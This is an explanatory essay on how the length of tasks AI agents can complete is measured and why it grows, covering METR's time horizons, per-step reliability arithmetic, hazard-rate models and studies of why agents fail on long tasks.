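# Will AI agents that manage only short sequences of actions soon manage long tasks?

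## What does the claim say, and what makes a task long?

An AI agent is an AI model, usually a language model such as GPT-4 or Claude, that works towards a goal by taking an action with software tools, seeing the result and choosing the next action. It might search the web, run a program, edit a file or send an email. The length of task an agent can finish without help matters because much paid work takes days or months, and an agent that can do only minutes of it still needs a person to plan the rest and combine the results.

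After the first popular agents appeared in 2023, people often complained that they could carry out a few actions in a row but broke down on anything longer. One reply is that agents had only just become able to string actions together, so the length they can manage should now grow fast. This exchange is out of date in software and mathematics, where by December 2026 the best agents manage far more than short sequences of actions. The argument is still unsettled for other kinds of work, and it is easier to judge once you know how an agent works.

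### An agent at work

A language model on its own only produces text. To make it an agent, a developer wraps it in a scaffold, software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), a report from the evaluation group METR, describes the usual arrangement. The scaffold sends the model a text that contains the goal and the kinds of action available. The model may write out some reasoning before it writes down an action. The scaffold carries out the action on a computer and adds the action and its outcome to the text. The model then reads the whole text again and picks another action. One action together with its result is a step.

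Suppose a programmer tells an agent that the test for shipping charges is failing and asks for a fix. The agent runs the tests and learns that the program charged shipping on an order of exactly 50 dollars, which should ship free. It searches for the file that sets the charge, opens it, and finds a line that makes shipping free for orders over 50 dollars. It changes the line to cover orders of 50 dollars or more. It runs the tests again, they pass, and it reports that it has finished. That took five steps, and before the fifth the model was reading the instruction plus the four earlier actions and their results.

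Now suppose the search had turned up two files, one of them an abandoned copy, and the agent had edited the copy. The final test would still fail, but the agent could complete the task if it worked out why. The relevant measure is therefore per-step reliability, the chance that the agent gets a step right or recovers from getting it wrong. A long task has many more steps than a short one where the agent must do one or the other.

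### The worry and the reply

The worry is that agents that seem competent over five steps fail over five hundred. That concern persisted long after the first clumsy systems. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, was still predicting that "the year of agents" would take more like a decade. The developer Simon Willison (2025) pointed out, though, that Karpathy had a demanding idea of an agent, something close to an employee or an intern.

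The reply makes three claims that can be true or false independently of one another. The first is about how long a task agents can manage at a given date. This can be measured, and the answer has changed a great deal since 2023.

The second is about speed. A technology can cross the threshold where it starts to work and then improve only slowly for decades, so the reply needs a mechanism that turns modest progress into much longer tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, a study of how language models carry out long procedures, describes one in which small gains in accuracy on a single step can compound into very large gains in the length of task a model completes.

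The third claim, often left unstated, is that the remaining failures are of a kind that improvement removes. More accurate steps will cure an agent that fails because of occasional slips, but they may not help one that was never told what the customer wanted. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra discussed a good test of this claim in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation published in Asterisk. Cotra asked whether Narayanan would change his mind if a small team built an agent that could reliably shop or plan a wedding, even if all its triple-checking made it too slow and expensive for anyone to buy. He said he would find this very convincing, but that at the time he had seen nothing to suggest that more computing alone, without new ideas, could solve reliability.

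### From Auto-GPT to the missing nines

Two free programs, Auto-GPT and BabyAGI, set off the first wave of enthusiasm. Their developers released them on 30 March and 2 April 2023, according to Latent Space's *The Anatomy of Autonomy*. Both programs called existing models in an endless loop to pursue a goal set by the user. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the results that April in *On AutoGPT* and found that Auto-GPT lost focus, went round in loops, left work half-finished and accomplished almost nothing.

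Mowshowitz also gave an early version of the reply. Auto-GPT split a goal into smaller and smaller sub-tasks until it reached one the model could do directly. Once a model could reliably do larger sub-tasks, he reasoned, a user could batch those and repeat the process at the next size up. He expected "a number of large step-jumps in capability" as the parts improved, but said he did not know how far the process could go.

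For the METR report, Kinniment and colleagues built four agents of this generation on GPT-4 and Claude and tested them on twelve tasks, from finding a password in a file system to retraining a language model to handle longer texts. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. In one run, an agent had to obtain a particular Harvard student's login details with a fake email (the student had agreed to this, and the researchers intercepted the messages). The agent took more than a hundred actions across more than a dozen sub-tasks, with almost no human help. But when it delegated the background research, it left out the student's link to Harvard, so the research came back about someone else with the same name, and the agent based its email on the wrong person.

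This is awkward for the simplest form of the reply. If the threshold is the ability to take many actions in a row, agents had already passed it in 2023, but they could not combine those actions into a finished job. Despite these failures, Kinniment and colleagues expected that further training of the same models could produce much more competent agents, and warned that their tests could not rule out dangerous abilities in the next generation.

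The reply in its simplest form has no obvious author. The nearest early statement comes from Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher who had worked on Google's Gemini models. In a March 2024 interview, *How to Build & Understand GPT-7's Mind*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to him that agents had not taken off because models could not keep working on a task for hours. Douglas disagreed and said that models lacked the necessary "nines of reliability". The phrase comes from engineering, where 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. He argued that a model that cannot chain tasks together with a high enough chance of success will not yield anything that looks like an agent, so agents might arrive suddenly, as a "step function". In his view, GPT-4-class models fell short, but the next increase in scale might add the extra nine, even if the usual measure of training progress barely changed.

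Patel objected that long tasks were hard precisely because an agent could fail somewhere in a row of ten or a hundred things. Douglas agreed, but said the problem was a 90% success rate on the basic task, and that chaining would stop being a problem at 99%. A chain of hundreds of steps would still usually fail at 99%, because the chances multiply, but he is right that greater reliability on each step makes longer tasks more achievable.

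Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher in the same conversation, added that an apparent threshold can result from how tasks are scored. Graders usually count only complete successes, so a model whose chance of getting every part right climbs from one in a thousand to one in a hundred still scores almost nothing, and later seems to acquire the ability all at once. On this account, the model improved steadily and only its score jumped. An observer who says that agents have "only just" begun to work may be describing the moment when steady progress became visible.

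None of this rested on measurements of agents. Douglas complained that nearly all tests posed single problems, and asked for tests that would measure how well models did on work lasting minutes, hours and days. By May 2025, when Patel returned to the subject in *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, Douglas had given up part of the diagnosis and thought that reliability had probably not been the limit. He pointed instead to missing context, changes that spread over many files, and tasks that lack a good feedback loop, meaning a quick and trustworthy signal of whether the work is right. Bricken still thought the limit was reliability. Their disagreement is about the third claim, because more nines of reliability would not supply context that an agent never had.

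### Four meanings of length

People in this debate use "long" to mean at least four things: the number of steps in a task, the time a skilled person would need for it (its human time), the time the agent spends running, and the amount of text the agent has to keep track of. Arguments about reliability are mostly about steps, while forecasts about jobs are mostly about human time.

The same task can be long by some of these four measures and short by others. Suppose a company wants to replace an outdated date function in 300 files of code. A person who edits each file by hand might need a day. An agent can write a short script that makes the change everywhere, run it, and then run the tests. That takes three steps and perhaps a few minutes, with hardly any text to remember because the model never reads the files. A less resourceful agent opens and edits the files one at a time, which takes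 600 steps and leaves it with the contents of 300 files to remember. If the company's tests take six hours, both agents run for a long time but spend most of it waiting.

Published examples of long tasks are just as mixed. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), an agent runs a simulated vending machine. Each chore is simple, such as ordering stock, setting prices or paying the daily fee, but a full run exceeds 20 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Luisa Rodriguez repeats Anthropic's figure that by late 2025 Claude could work alone for more than 30 hours on a chat application. That figure is the time Claude ran, not the time a team of programmers would have needed.

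METR, whose measurements dominate this subject, measures a task's length in human time but requires the task to be a coherent piece of work that nobody could trivially split into independent parts. In METR's example, a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that only someone who remembers what they have already tried can understand. By this rule, the 300 files are not a day-long task either, because a manager could divide them among 300 people.

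### The time horizon

METR introduced its measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a year after Douglas had asked for something like it. An agent's time horizon is the human time of the tasks at which it is predicted to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the group posts its results, sets out the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It has the agent attempt each task several times. Then it fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time, and reads off the point at which the curve crosses 50%. The curve is logistic in the logarithm of time, which can be written as

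p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the formula gives one half. For an 80% chance, (t/h)^k has to equal one quarter, so with k = 1 the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

In early 2025, METR found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour at a 50% success rate and about 15 minutes at 80%. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* extends the same curve to 99% and gets less than a minute, but warns that data are thin at that end. The drop was much steeper for Claude Opus 4.5, from 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% to 27 minutes at 80%, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported in December 2025. Because the horizon depends so much on the success rate, a horizon quoted without one is incomplete.

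The horizon measures task length by how long a person would take, not by how long the agent runs. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions: they look up less and often write a program in one go. The horizon also doesn't guarantee success on every task of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. These results look more like a set of tasks the agent can do and a set it cannot, with some in between, than like an equal chance of success on each task.

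The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and automatic scoring. The people METR timed had no prior context for them, so a two-hour horizon is a comparison with a new hire or a freelancer, not with someone who has worked on the project for years. Epoch AI uses email to show why context matters outside the laboratory. Most messages take far less than an hour to write, and a model with a one-hour horizon could easily produce the sentences, but it does not know whether its user wants the job on offer or what the user and the recipient agreed last week.

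The time a task takes humans is also an imperfect guide to how hard it is for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. The reanalysis found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Some of the early growth in horizons thus required relatively little improvement in ability.

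Even with that discount, the premise that agents manage only short tasks is no longer true of software. Timothy B. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes, and that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours by February 2026, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because its tasks were no longer hard enough. Rodriguez notes that AI has also helped settle a mathematics problem that had been open for 87 years.

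The worry remains stronger for tasks whose results can't be checked automatically. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that even in computing, agents manage much shorter tasks in everyday work than their benchmark scores imply.

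## Why would slightly better steps make much longer tasks possible?

Sholto Douglas's argument about nines of reliability rests on a short calculation. Let p be per-step reliability. Suppose that a task has n steps, that one unrepaired mistake ruins it, and that a mistake on one step makes a mistake on the next neither more nor less likely. The agent then finishes with chance p^n. To find the length it completes half the time, set p^n equal to 0.5 and take logarithms:

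n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time has a 50% chance of completing about 7 steps without an error. At 99% reliability, that length rises to 69 steps, and at 99.9% it rises to 693. When errors are rare, the length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate roughly doubles it. For example, improving from 99% to 99.5% takes the agent from 69 steps to 138.

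That last improvement would hardly be noticeable in tests of single steps, but it would make a large difference on long tasks. The following table shows the effect for an agent whose error rate halves with each new version.

| Errors per step | Length completed half the time | Success on a 100-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 steps | 0.003% |
| 5% | 14 steps | 0.6% |
| 2.5% | 27 steps | 8% |
| 1.25% | 55 steps | 28% |
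| 0.63% | 111 steps | 53% |
| 0.31% | 221 steps | 73% |

A user with a 100-step job would dismiss the first three versions of the agent, but the fifth would complete the job more than half the time. Errors fell at the same pace throughout, but the agent became useful suddenly because the job is worth nothing until every step is right.

If the error rate keeps falling by the same proportion, the length of task an agent can manage grows exponentially, but the calculation gives no reason to expect errors to keep falling. The reply is that if agents have only just begun to work, their mistakes are probably crude and easy to fix, so the first few halvings should come quickly. That is plausible, but the argument weakens with each halving, and an agent whose error rate stays at 1% also stays at 69 steps. Agents can partly get around this by taking fewer steps, like the one that wrote a script instead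 of editing 300 files by hand.

### The half-life of an agent

Real tasks don't divide neatly into equal steps, so it isn't obvious that the calculation applies to them. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, tried it on METR's results for 170 tasks. Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, replaced METR's curve with one that assumes an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task's human time. Statisticians call the chance of failing in the next moment, given survival so far, the hazard, so this is a constant-hazard model. Under it, success falls exponentially with length, and each agent has a half-life, as a radioactive isotope does. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of human time t is

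p(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

Ord found that this curve fits about as well as METR's overall, better for some agents and worse for others, even though it has one adjustable number and METR's has two. He judged the fit from the plots and left a formal test to others.

The model explains why an agent with an eight-hour time horizon can't do sixteen hours of work by working twice. On Ord's account, an agent with a 50% chance of getting Monday's work right has only a 25% chance of getting both Monday's and Tuesday's right, because doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An hour's work is equally likely to succeed whether it counts as one task or as six ten-minute ones, since the chance depends on the total time the work would take a human.

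Ord also used the model to estimate horizons at success rates that METR had not measured. An agent's 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon, its 90% horizon a seventh, its 99% horizon a seventieth and its 99.9% horizon a seven-hundredth. Ord converted these fractions into delays using METR's finding that horizons doubled about every seven months. Agents would manage a task of a given length 80% of the time about a year after they managed it half the time. They would reach 99% about four years after that halfway point, and each further nine, such as the step from 99% to 99.9%, would take two more years. For someone who can hand over work only at 99% reliability, METR's headline 50% horizon would therefore be a forecast for about four years ahead.

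### Testing the model against 80% horizons

METR's estimates of the 80% horizon allow a direct test of the constant-hazard model. Under that model, an agent completes a task of length t with probability 0.5^(t/h), where h is its 50% horizon. Setting this probability to 0.8 gives t/h = ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) ≈ 0.32, so the model requires every agent's 80% horizon to be about 0.32 times its 50% horizon.

The measured ratios of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon are lower than the constant-hazard model predicts. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 26 minutes for 80%. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later OpenAI model built for programming, the figures were about 2 hours 40 minutes and 30 minutes. Both ratios are about 0.19. Under the constant-hazard model, the 80% horizons would have been about 44 and 52 minutes.

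Estimates for any one model are rough. METR (2026) reported that its estimate of GPT-5's 50% horizon rose by 55%, to 214 minutes, when it enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228. But 80% horizons are generally much shorter than 50% horizons. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a later version of METR's original paper, gives 80% horizons a quarter to a sixth as long as 50% ones. Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon is only 0.09 times its 50% horizon.

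The simplest explanation is that tasks of the same length are not equally hard for an agent. A hypothetical agent might fail at a constant rate within every task, but have a half-life of 19 hours on half its tasks and 38 minutes on the other half. Across all its tasks, its 50% horizon would be 137 minutes and its 80% horizon about 26 minutes, the same as GPT-5's. The harder tasks bring its average success rate below 80% even at fairly short lengths, while the easier tasks keep the average from falling quickly at longer ones.

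Repeated attempts at the same task confirm that an agent's chance of success differs sharply from task to task. METR usually launches six attempts at each task. GPT-5's attempts all had the same outcome on about two-thirds of tasks of roughly two hours. If it had a 50% chance of success on every such task, six attempts would all agree on only about 3% of them. Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed METR's data for 26 AI systems and found that all attempts at a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if each attempt had succeeded independently with the probability given by METR's curve.

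Trying again makes up for unreliability only if an agent's failures vary from one attempt to the next. An agent with an even chance of success on each independent attempt will succeed at least once in three attempts seven times out of eight. But an agent that always fails the same third of tasks will never complete more than two-thirds of them, however often it tries.

Some of the shortfall comes from how METR fits its curve. METR (2026) studied its own modelling choices and found that a few failures on very easy tasks flatten the whole curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. When the analyst edited Claude Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the record was strictly better, and the 80% horizon nearly doubled to just over 2 hours. That was still only about a quarter of the 50% horizon.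 Errors in the human times also bias the 80% horizon downwards, perhaps by a fifth, though the analyst could not rule out anything from no effect to a half.

Specialists disagree about how much the spread in difficulty matters. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted a model in which tasks of equal length vary in difficulty. Its estimate of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon on a randomly chosen task was less than a minute, compared with METR's 15 minutes. METR staff replied that their method already averages over easy and hard tasks. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice METR's for recent leading models. So the published 80% horizons could be much too high or much too low, and the repeated attempts are stronger evidence against a constant hazard.

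### Does an agent become safer as it goes on?

Another objection is that agents become less likely to fail the further they get. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers use for the lifetimes of machine parts:

p(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

Here s sets the scale and κ sets how the hazard changes. If κ is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is Ord's. If κ is above 1, the hazard rises, as it does for a part that wears out. If κ is below 1, the hazard falls, so an agent that gets through the start of a task will probably finish it. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every AI model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. A κ of 0.7 implies that the 80% horizon is 0.2 times as long as the 50% horizon, which is close to the ratio for GPT-5.

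Ord changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February 2026, where he wrote that AI agents probably do not have a constant hazard. If they don't, his original model underestimated their success rates on tasks longer than their 50% horizon and overestimated them on shorter ones.

He may have conceded too much. The invented agent with two kinds of task has a constant hazard within each task, but its failure rate averaged over all tasks falls with length. This happens because the agent already fails almost all long tasks of the hard kind, so they can hardly lower the average success rate further. A curve fitted to the average would suggest that the agent becomes more reliable as it works. Ord had raised this possibility in his 2025 essay, and *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proved that it is general. Whenever METR's kind of curve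 puts the 80% horizon at a quarter of the 50% horizon or less, tasks with either constant or rising hazards could have produced it.

Zhao avoids this problem by using repeated attempts at the same task. If the hazard is constant, an agent that solves a one-hour task with chance q has chance q² of solving it twice in a row, and the same chance of solving a two-hour task of the same kind once. This holds for both easy and hard kinds of task, so in any mixture of them, two successes in a row on one-hour tasks should be as common as single successes on two-hour tasks. If the hazard rises during a task, doubling the length lowers the success rate more than repeating the task does, so the two rates match at a task length under two hours. If the hazard falls, they match at a length over two hours.

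In METR's first data release, the typical leading model was about as likely to succeed at two tasks of the same length as at one task only 1.3 times as long. In the second release, the figure was 1.4. A constant hazard would make both figures 2. Zhao found no model with a falling hazard, and the results for the five leading models in the first release favoured a rising one. The evidence from the second release was weaker, and it disappeared when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed people on.

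The test assumes that attempts made at different times are independent, and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. Even if both assumptions hold, a rising hazard could mean that errors pile up within a run, or that longer tasks are harder for AI than the time humans take would suggest. METR's data can't distinguish these explanations because each task comes in only one length.

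Experiments that vary the length of a single kind of task can show whether the hazard, the chance of failing at each step, stays constant. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine language models on artificial tasks of up to 32 steps. In one task, the agent follows a hidden chain and has to inspect each link to find the next. If the hazard is constant, doubling the chain's length squares the chance of success. Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-72B followed 87% of eight-link chains, so it should have followed about 76% of sixteen-link chains, but it followed only 13%. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 67% to 27%, when a constant hazard would have left it at 45%. Across all of Mittal's long runs, accuracy on single steps fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. Part of this drop may come from self-conditioning, the tendency of a model to make more mistakes once its earlier ones are in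 the text.

Even so, the p^n formula fit the fall in success better than the alternatives in 28 of Mittal's 36 combinations of model and task type. The models were older or smaller, well behind the best of late 2026, so these results are weak evidence about current agents. Still, Mittal's runs and Zhao's analysis together leave the falling hazard without good support.

### Agents that repair their mistakes

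Programmers make mistakes all day and still finish projects that last months, because they find most of the mistakes and fix them. Per-step reliability already allows for this, but it helps to separate the two ingredients. Let e be the chance that the agent makes a slip on a given step, and r the chance that it notices the slip and repairs it. Only unrepaired slips are fatal, so

p = 1 − e(1 − r)

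and the length completed half the time is roughly 0.69 / (e(1 − r)). Take an agent that slips on 1% of steps. With no ability to repair, it reaches 69 steps. If it repairs half its slips it reaches 138, at 90% it reaches 693, and at 99% about 6,900. The formula keeps its shape, but the agent can now extend its range a hundredfold without getting any better at doing things right first time. Having several copies of a model vote on each step is another way to reduce the share of slips that survive.

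Repairs take steps of their own, and the agent can slip on those too. Suppose the agent catches every slip, and that each repair takes five steps. At a slip rate of 1%, each step of progress costs 1.05 steps on average, which is hardly noticeable. At 10% it costs two steps, and at 18% it costs ten. Above 20%, repairs create new work faster than the agent can clear it, and it may never finish. (In general the cost is 1/(1 − ce), where c is the number of steps in a repair.)

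This is a real threshold, and it supports the reply better than p^n does. Near the limit, a small improvement in single steps turns an agent that keeps acting without ever finishing into one that finishes slowly, and a little more improvement makes it finish quickly. The loops that Zvi Mowshowitz saw in Auto-GPT look like the behavior of an agent on the wrong side of the limit, although nobody measured its slip rate.

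There is some evidence that agents have become better at recovering from errors. METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reviewed the records of about 60 failed runs and found that a newer model adapted to its mistakes much better than GPT-4, which tended to repeat actions that had already failed. OpenAI says it has watched GPT-5.1-Codex-Max work for more than 24 hours at a stretch, fixing failed tests until it delivered a working result. This is a developer describing its own product, but the behaviour is what the formula would lead us to expect.

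People may still be better than agents at catching their own mistakes. Ord noticed that METR's human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. If their risk of failure per minute had stayed constant, they would have had about a 6% chance of success at twelve hours, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. They may have been correcting earlier mistakes. The figures may also mix stronger and weaker testers, which would produce the same pattern, as a mixture of easy and hard tasks does for agents.

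An agent can repair only the mistakes it notices, so r depends on the task as well as on the agent. A programming agent whose change breaks something sees a failed test within minutes. The 2023 agent that researched the wrong student got no such signal, and carried the mistake into its email. METR's researchers likewise found that agents struggled when they had no clear feedback or had to find information themselves. An agent that repairs 90% of its mistakes in software might repair almost none when it negotiates a contract, and it would then manage hundreds of steps in software but only dozens in the negotiation.

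### What is left of the argument

Modest gains per step still multiply the length of task an agent can manage, but the size of the multiplier is uncertain. Differences in difficulty between tasks don't affect the multiplier. If the agent's failure rate halves on every task, it can go twice as far on easy and hard tasks alike, and so twice as far overall. The multiplier does change if the hazard rises or falls during a task. With Hamilton's κ at 0.6, halving the hazard throughout would make tasks about 3.2 times longer. With Zhao's estimates for leading models, it would make them only 1.3 to 1.4 times longer. Halving the hazard at regular intervals would still produce exponential growth at these lower figures, but each doubling of length would take two or more halvings instead of one.

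Ord's figures for high success rates are much less reliable. The 80% horizon is not a fixed third of the 50% horizon, and at 99% the candidate curves give very different horizons. Ord noted that the Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of the length METR's curve does, though both fit the available data about equally well. He now calls such horizons "deeply uncertain". In a note on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) estimated that measuring them would take about 300 highly varied tasks in every band of length. Far fewer than 1% of those tasks could be faulty, since an agent that failed 2% of tasks because of faults in them would appear to have no 99% horizon at all. The estimate of a four-year wait for 99% reliability was a reasonable deduction from a simple model, but there is no longer much reason to rely on it.

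The calculation also assumes that every failure is random, but many are not. If an agent fails a task at every attempt, there may be one step it never gets right, and it would still fail if it got slightly better at all the others. Whether better models can complete such steps depends on why the agent fails at them.

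## Why do agents fail on long tasks?

A co-author of METR's original time-horizon paper has suggested five reasons why longer tasks are harder for current AI models:

- They have more steps, so a random error is more likely to ruin them.
- They take a model into situations unlike its training and fill its text with its own mistakes, which it may then copy.
- They require the agent to manage its time and resources.
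- They are less well defined, so they need judgement or taste.
- They need narrower expertise.

The co-author drew the list largely from experience at METR and asked for experiments to tell the explanations apart. Several of these causes can affect the same run. Other writers add a sixth cause, that long projects depend on knowledge people pick up only by working on them.

### Slips on easy steps

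The METR co-author is sure that random errors partly explain the failures, for people as well as for AI, but doubts the simple version of this explanation. An hour of human work doesn't correspond to a fixed number of agent steps. METR's data also seemed to show the failure rate falling during a task, though Zhao's analysis leaves little support for that. Random error alone can't explain why the same model has different time horizons in different fields.

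In *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, Ududec found a similar gap in METR's results. Ududec treated each task as a chain of steps that the agent has to do well enough, and let the risk of failure depend on the AI model, the task and its length. This accounted for the way certain models tended to do unexpectedly well or badly on the same tasks. But some groups of tasks were still harder or easier than predicted for the same models. That may only reflect the tasks METR happened to choose, or the tasks in each group may share a demand that their length doesn't capture.

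*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* tested how much damage slips do on their own by giving a model both the plan and the knowledge it needed, so that it only had to carry out the plan. The model received a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn it got one word, and had to look up the word's number and add it to a running total. If "river" stands for 14, "chair" for −30 and "stone" for 52, the correct totals after each word are 14, −16 and 36.

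The researchers gave this task to seven open models with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), including four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 and three of Google's Gemma 3. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but the best model, the largest Qwen3, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. By the p^n formula, it therefore made an error on at least 4.5% of turns on average.

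Larger models lasted for more turns, and the gains showed no sign of tailing off, though the researchers had at most four sizes from one family to compare. The larger models' advantage can't have come from knowing more or planning better, because the task required neither. They may have lasted longer because they contain more redundant circuitry, which averages out errors. But when the researchers imitated this redundancy by taking the majority answer from several attempts by a smaller model, accuracy barely improved.

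Reasoning before answering helped far more. In a second test, the researchers looked for the longest list of words that a model, given all the words at once, could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, even the very large models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed no more than six words. Among the leading reasoning models of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Grok 4 384, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and GPT-5 2,176.

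If errors are independent, those results imply that Gemini 2.5 Pro made one mistake in about 540 steps and GPT-5 one in about 9,800. Both would score above 99.8% on a test of single steps, but GPT-5 went 18 times as far.

These slips become rarer as models improve. The researchers warn that success on their task is necessary for long real-world work but not sufficient. Real agents have to choose among many possible actions, but they can undo some of their mistakes. An agent with a computer would also write a short program to do the adding.

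### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

In the running-total experiment, models became less accurate in later turns. The growing length of the text may have confused them, or they may have been responding to their own earlier mistakes in it, which is called self-conditioning.

To separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier mistakes, the researchers rewrote the record of the conversation. In one version all the model's earlier answers were correct, and in others a set share were wrong. They measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with a perfect record, the models did worse than on the first turn, so length does some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the record rose.

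A likely reason is that language models learn by predicting how a text continues. If a text contains a string of wrong answers, another wrong answer is a plausible continuation. The same tendency helps a model pick up a pattern from a few worked examples that a user shows it.

Making models larger fixed only one of the two problems. DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and the largest version of Qwen3, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the record was correct, but they still got worse when the record contained errors.

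Reasoning did solve the problem, at least on this task. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were as accurate after a record of entirely wrong answers as after a correct one. One possible explanation is reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at a task instead of for continuing a text plausibly. Another is that the models worked out each turn from scratch, since their reasoning did not refer to their earlier answers. If so, reasoning may not solve the problem in real projects, because an agent halfway through writing a program, for example, can't ignore the code it has already written.

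Two simpler remedies had mixed results. When the researchers told models to recheck their earlier totals, the Gemma models improved until the checks used up their space for text and accuracy collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models made arithmetic mistakes in the checks. Showing a model only its most recent turns worked better, but this task requires remembering only the latest total, so the method suits few other tasks.

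There are signs of self-conditioning in more realistic tests too. The researchers read through records of failed runs and found that agents kept repeating or building on an earlier mistake in about 20% of failures on GAIA (a set of questions for general assistants), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (a text simulation of household chores). These figures are rough, because the researchers judged each case by hand and an agent may also repeat itself because it has no better idea.

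Repetition is especially common in small models. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examines agents that repeat a call to a software tool immediately after watching it fail. Deleting the failed call from the agent's text removes what it might copy, but also the information about what went wrong. *DeLoop* (2026) reports that agents are more likely to loop when their scaffold compresses the record of what they have done. Training a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters on examples of its own loops cut looping from 57.3% to 6.1%, without making the model larger.

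Besides self-conditioning, the METR co-author worries more broadly that long tasks are unfamiliar to models. Models first learn from text written by people, and the tasks in their later training were probably far shorter than a 16-hour job that fills tens of millions of tokens. An agent many hours into such a job is reading mostly its own output, which may be unlike anything in its training. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that a model's own earlier output can harm its accuracy even when that output is irrelevant to the problem. It proposes having the model summarise its work and continue from the summary, since models are reliable when they have little to read.

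The co-author expects simple versions of this explanation to fail, as simple versions of the random-error explanation did, but thinks a more sophisticated version could be important. The evidence so far is strong for older models that don't reason and much weaker for recent ones.

### Bad plans and lost information

An agent can carry out every step accurately and still fail because it chose the wrong steps. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) used a set of tests called HORIZON to try to find out how common this is. The tests covered using websites, running commands on an operating system, querying databases, and moving blocks with two simulated robot arms.

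The researchers started with short tasks they knew were solvable and made them longer in two ways. In the operating-system and database tests, they added steps the agent could not skip, such as checking permissions or filtering the data again. In the website and robot tests, they joined several separate tasks into one request. They measured a task's length by the fewest actions needed to complete it, so an easy task didn't count as long just because an agent wasted 50 actions on it.

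They then ran GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 on the tasks, 3,132 times in all, and 36% of the runs succeeded. As the tasks got longer, success rates held up at first and then dropped sharply. The drop was steepest in the robot tests, where GPT-5-mini succeeded 93%, 41%, 26% and 7% of the time at four increasing lengths, and Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 96%, 26%, 11% and 4%. Agents on websites also broke down when tasks were made only slightly longer, while those working with operating systems and databases could handle larger increases in length.

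In every domain except robotics, the gap between the two models narrowed on the longest tasks. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that more powerful models alone won't solve the problem. But success rates always converge as they approach zero, even when one model can still go much further than the other.

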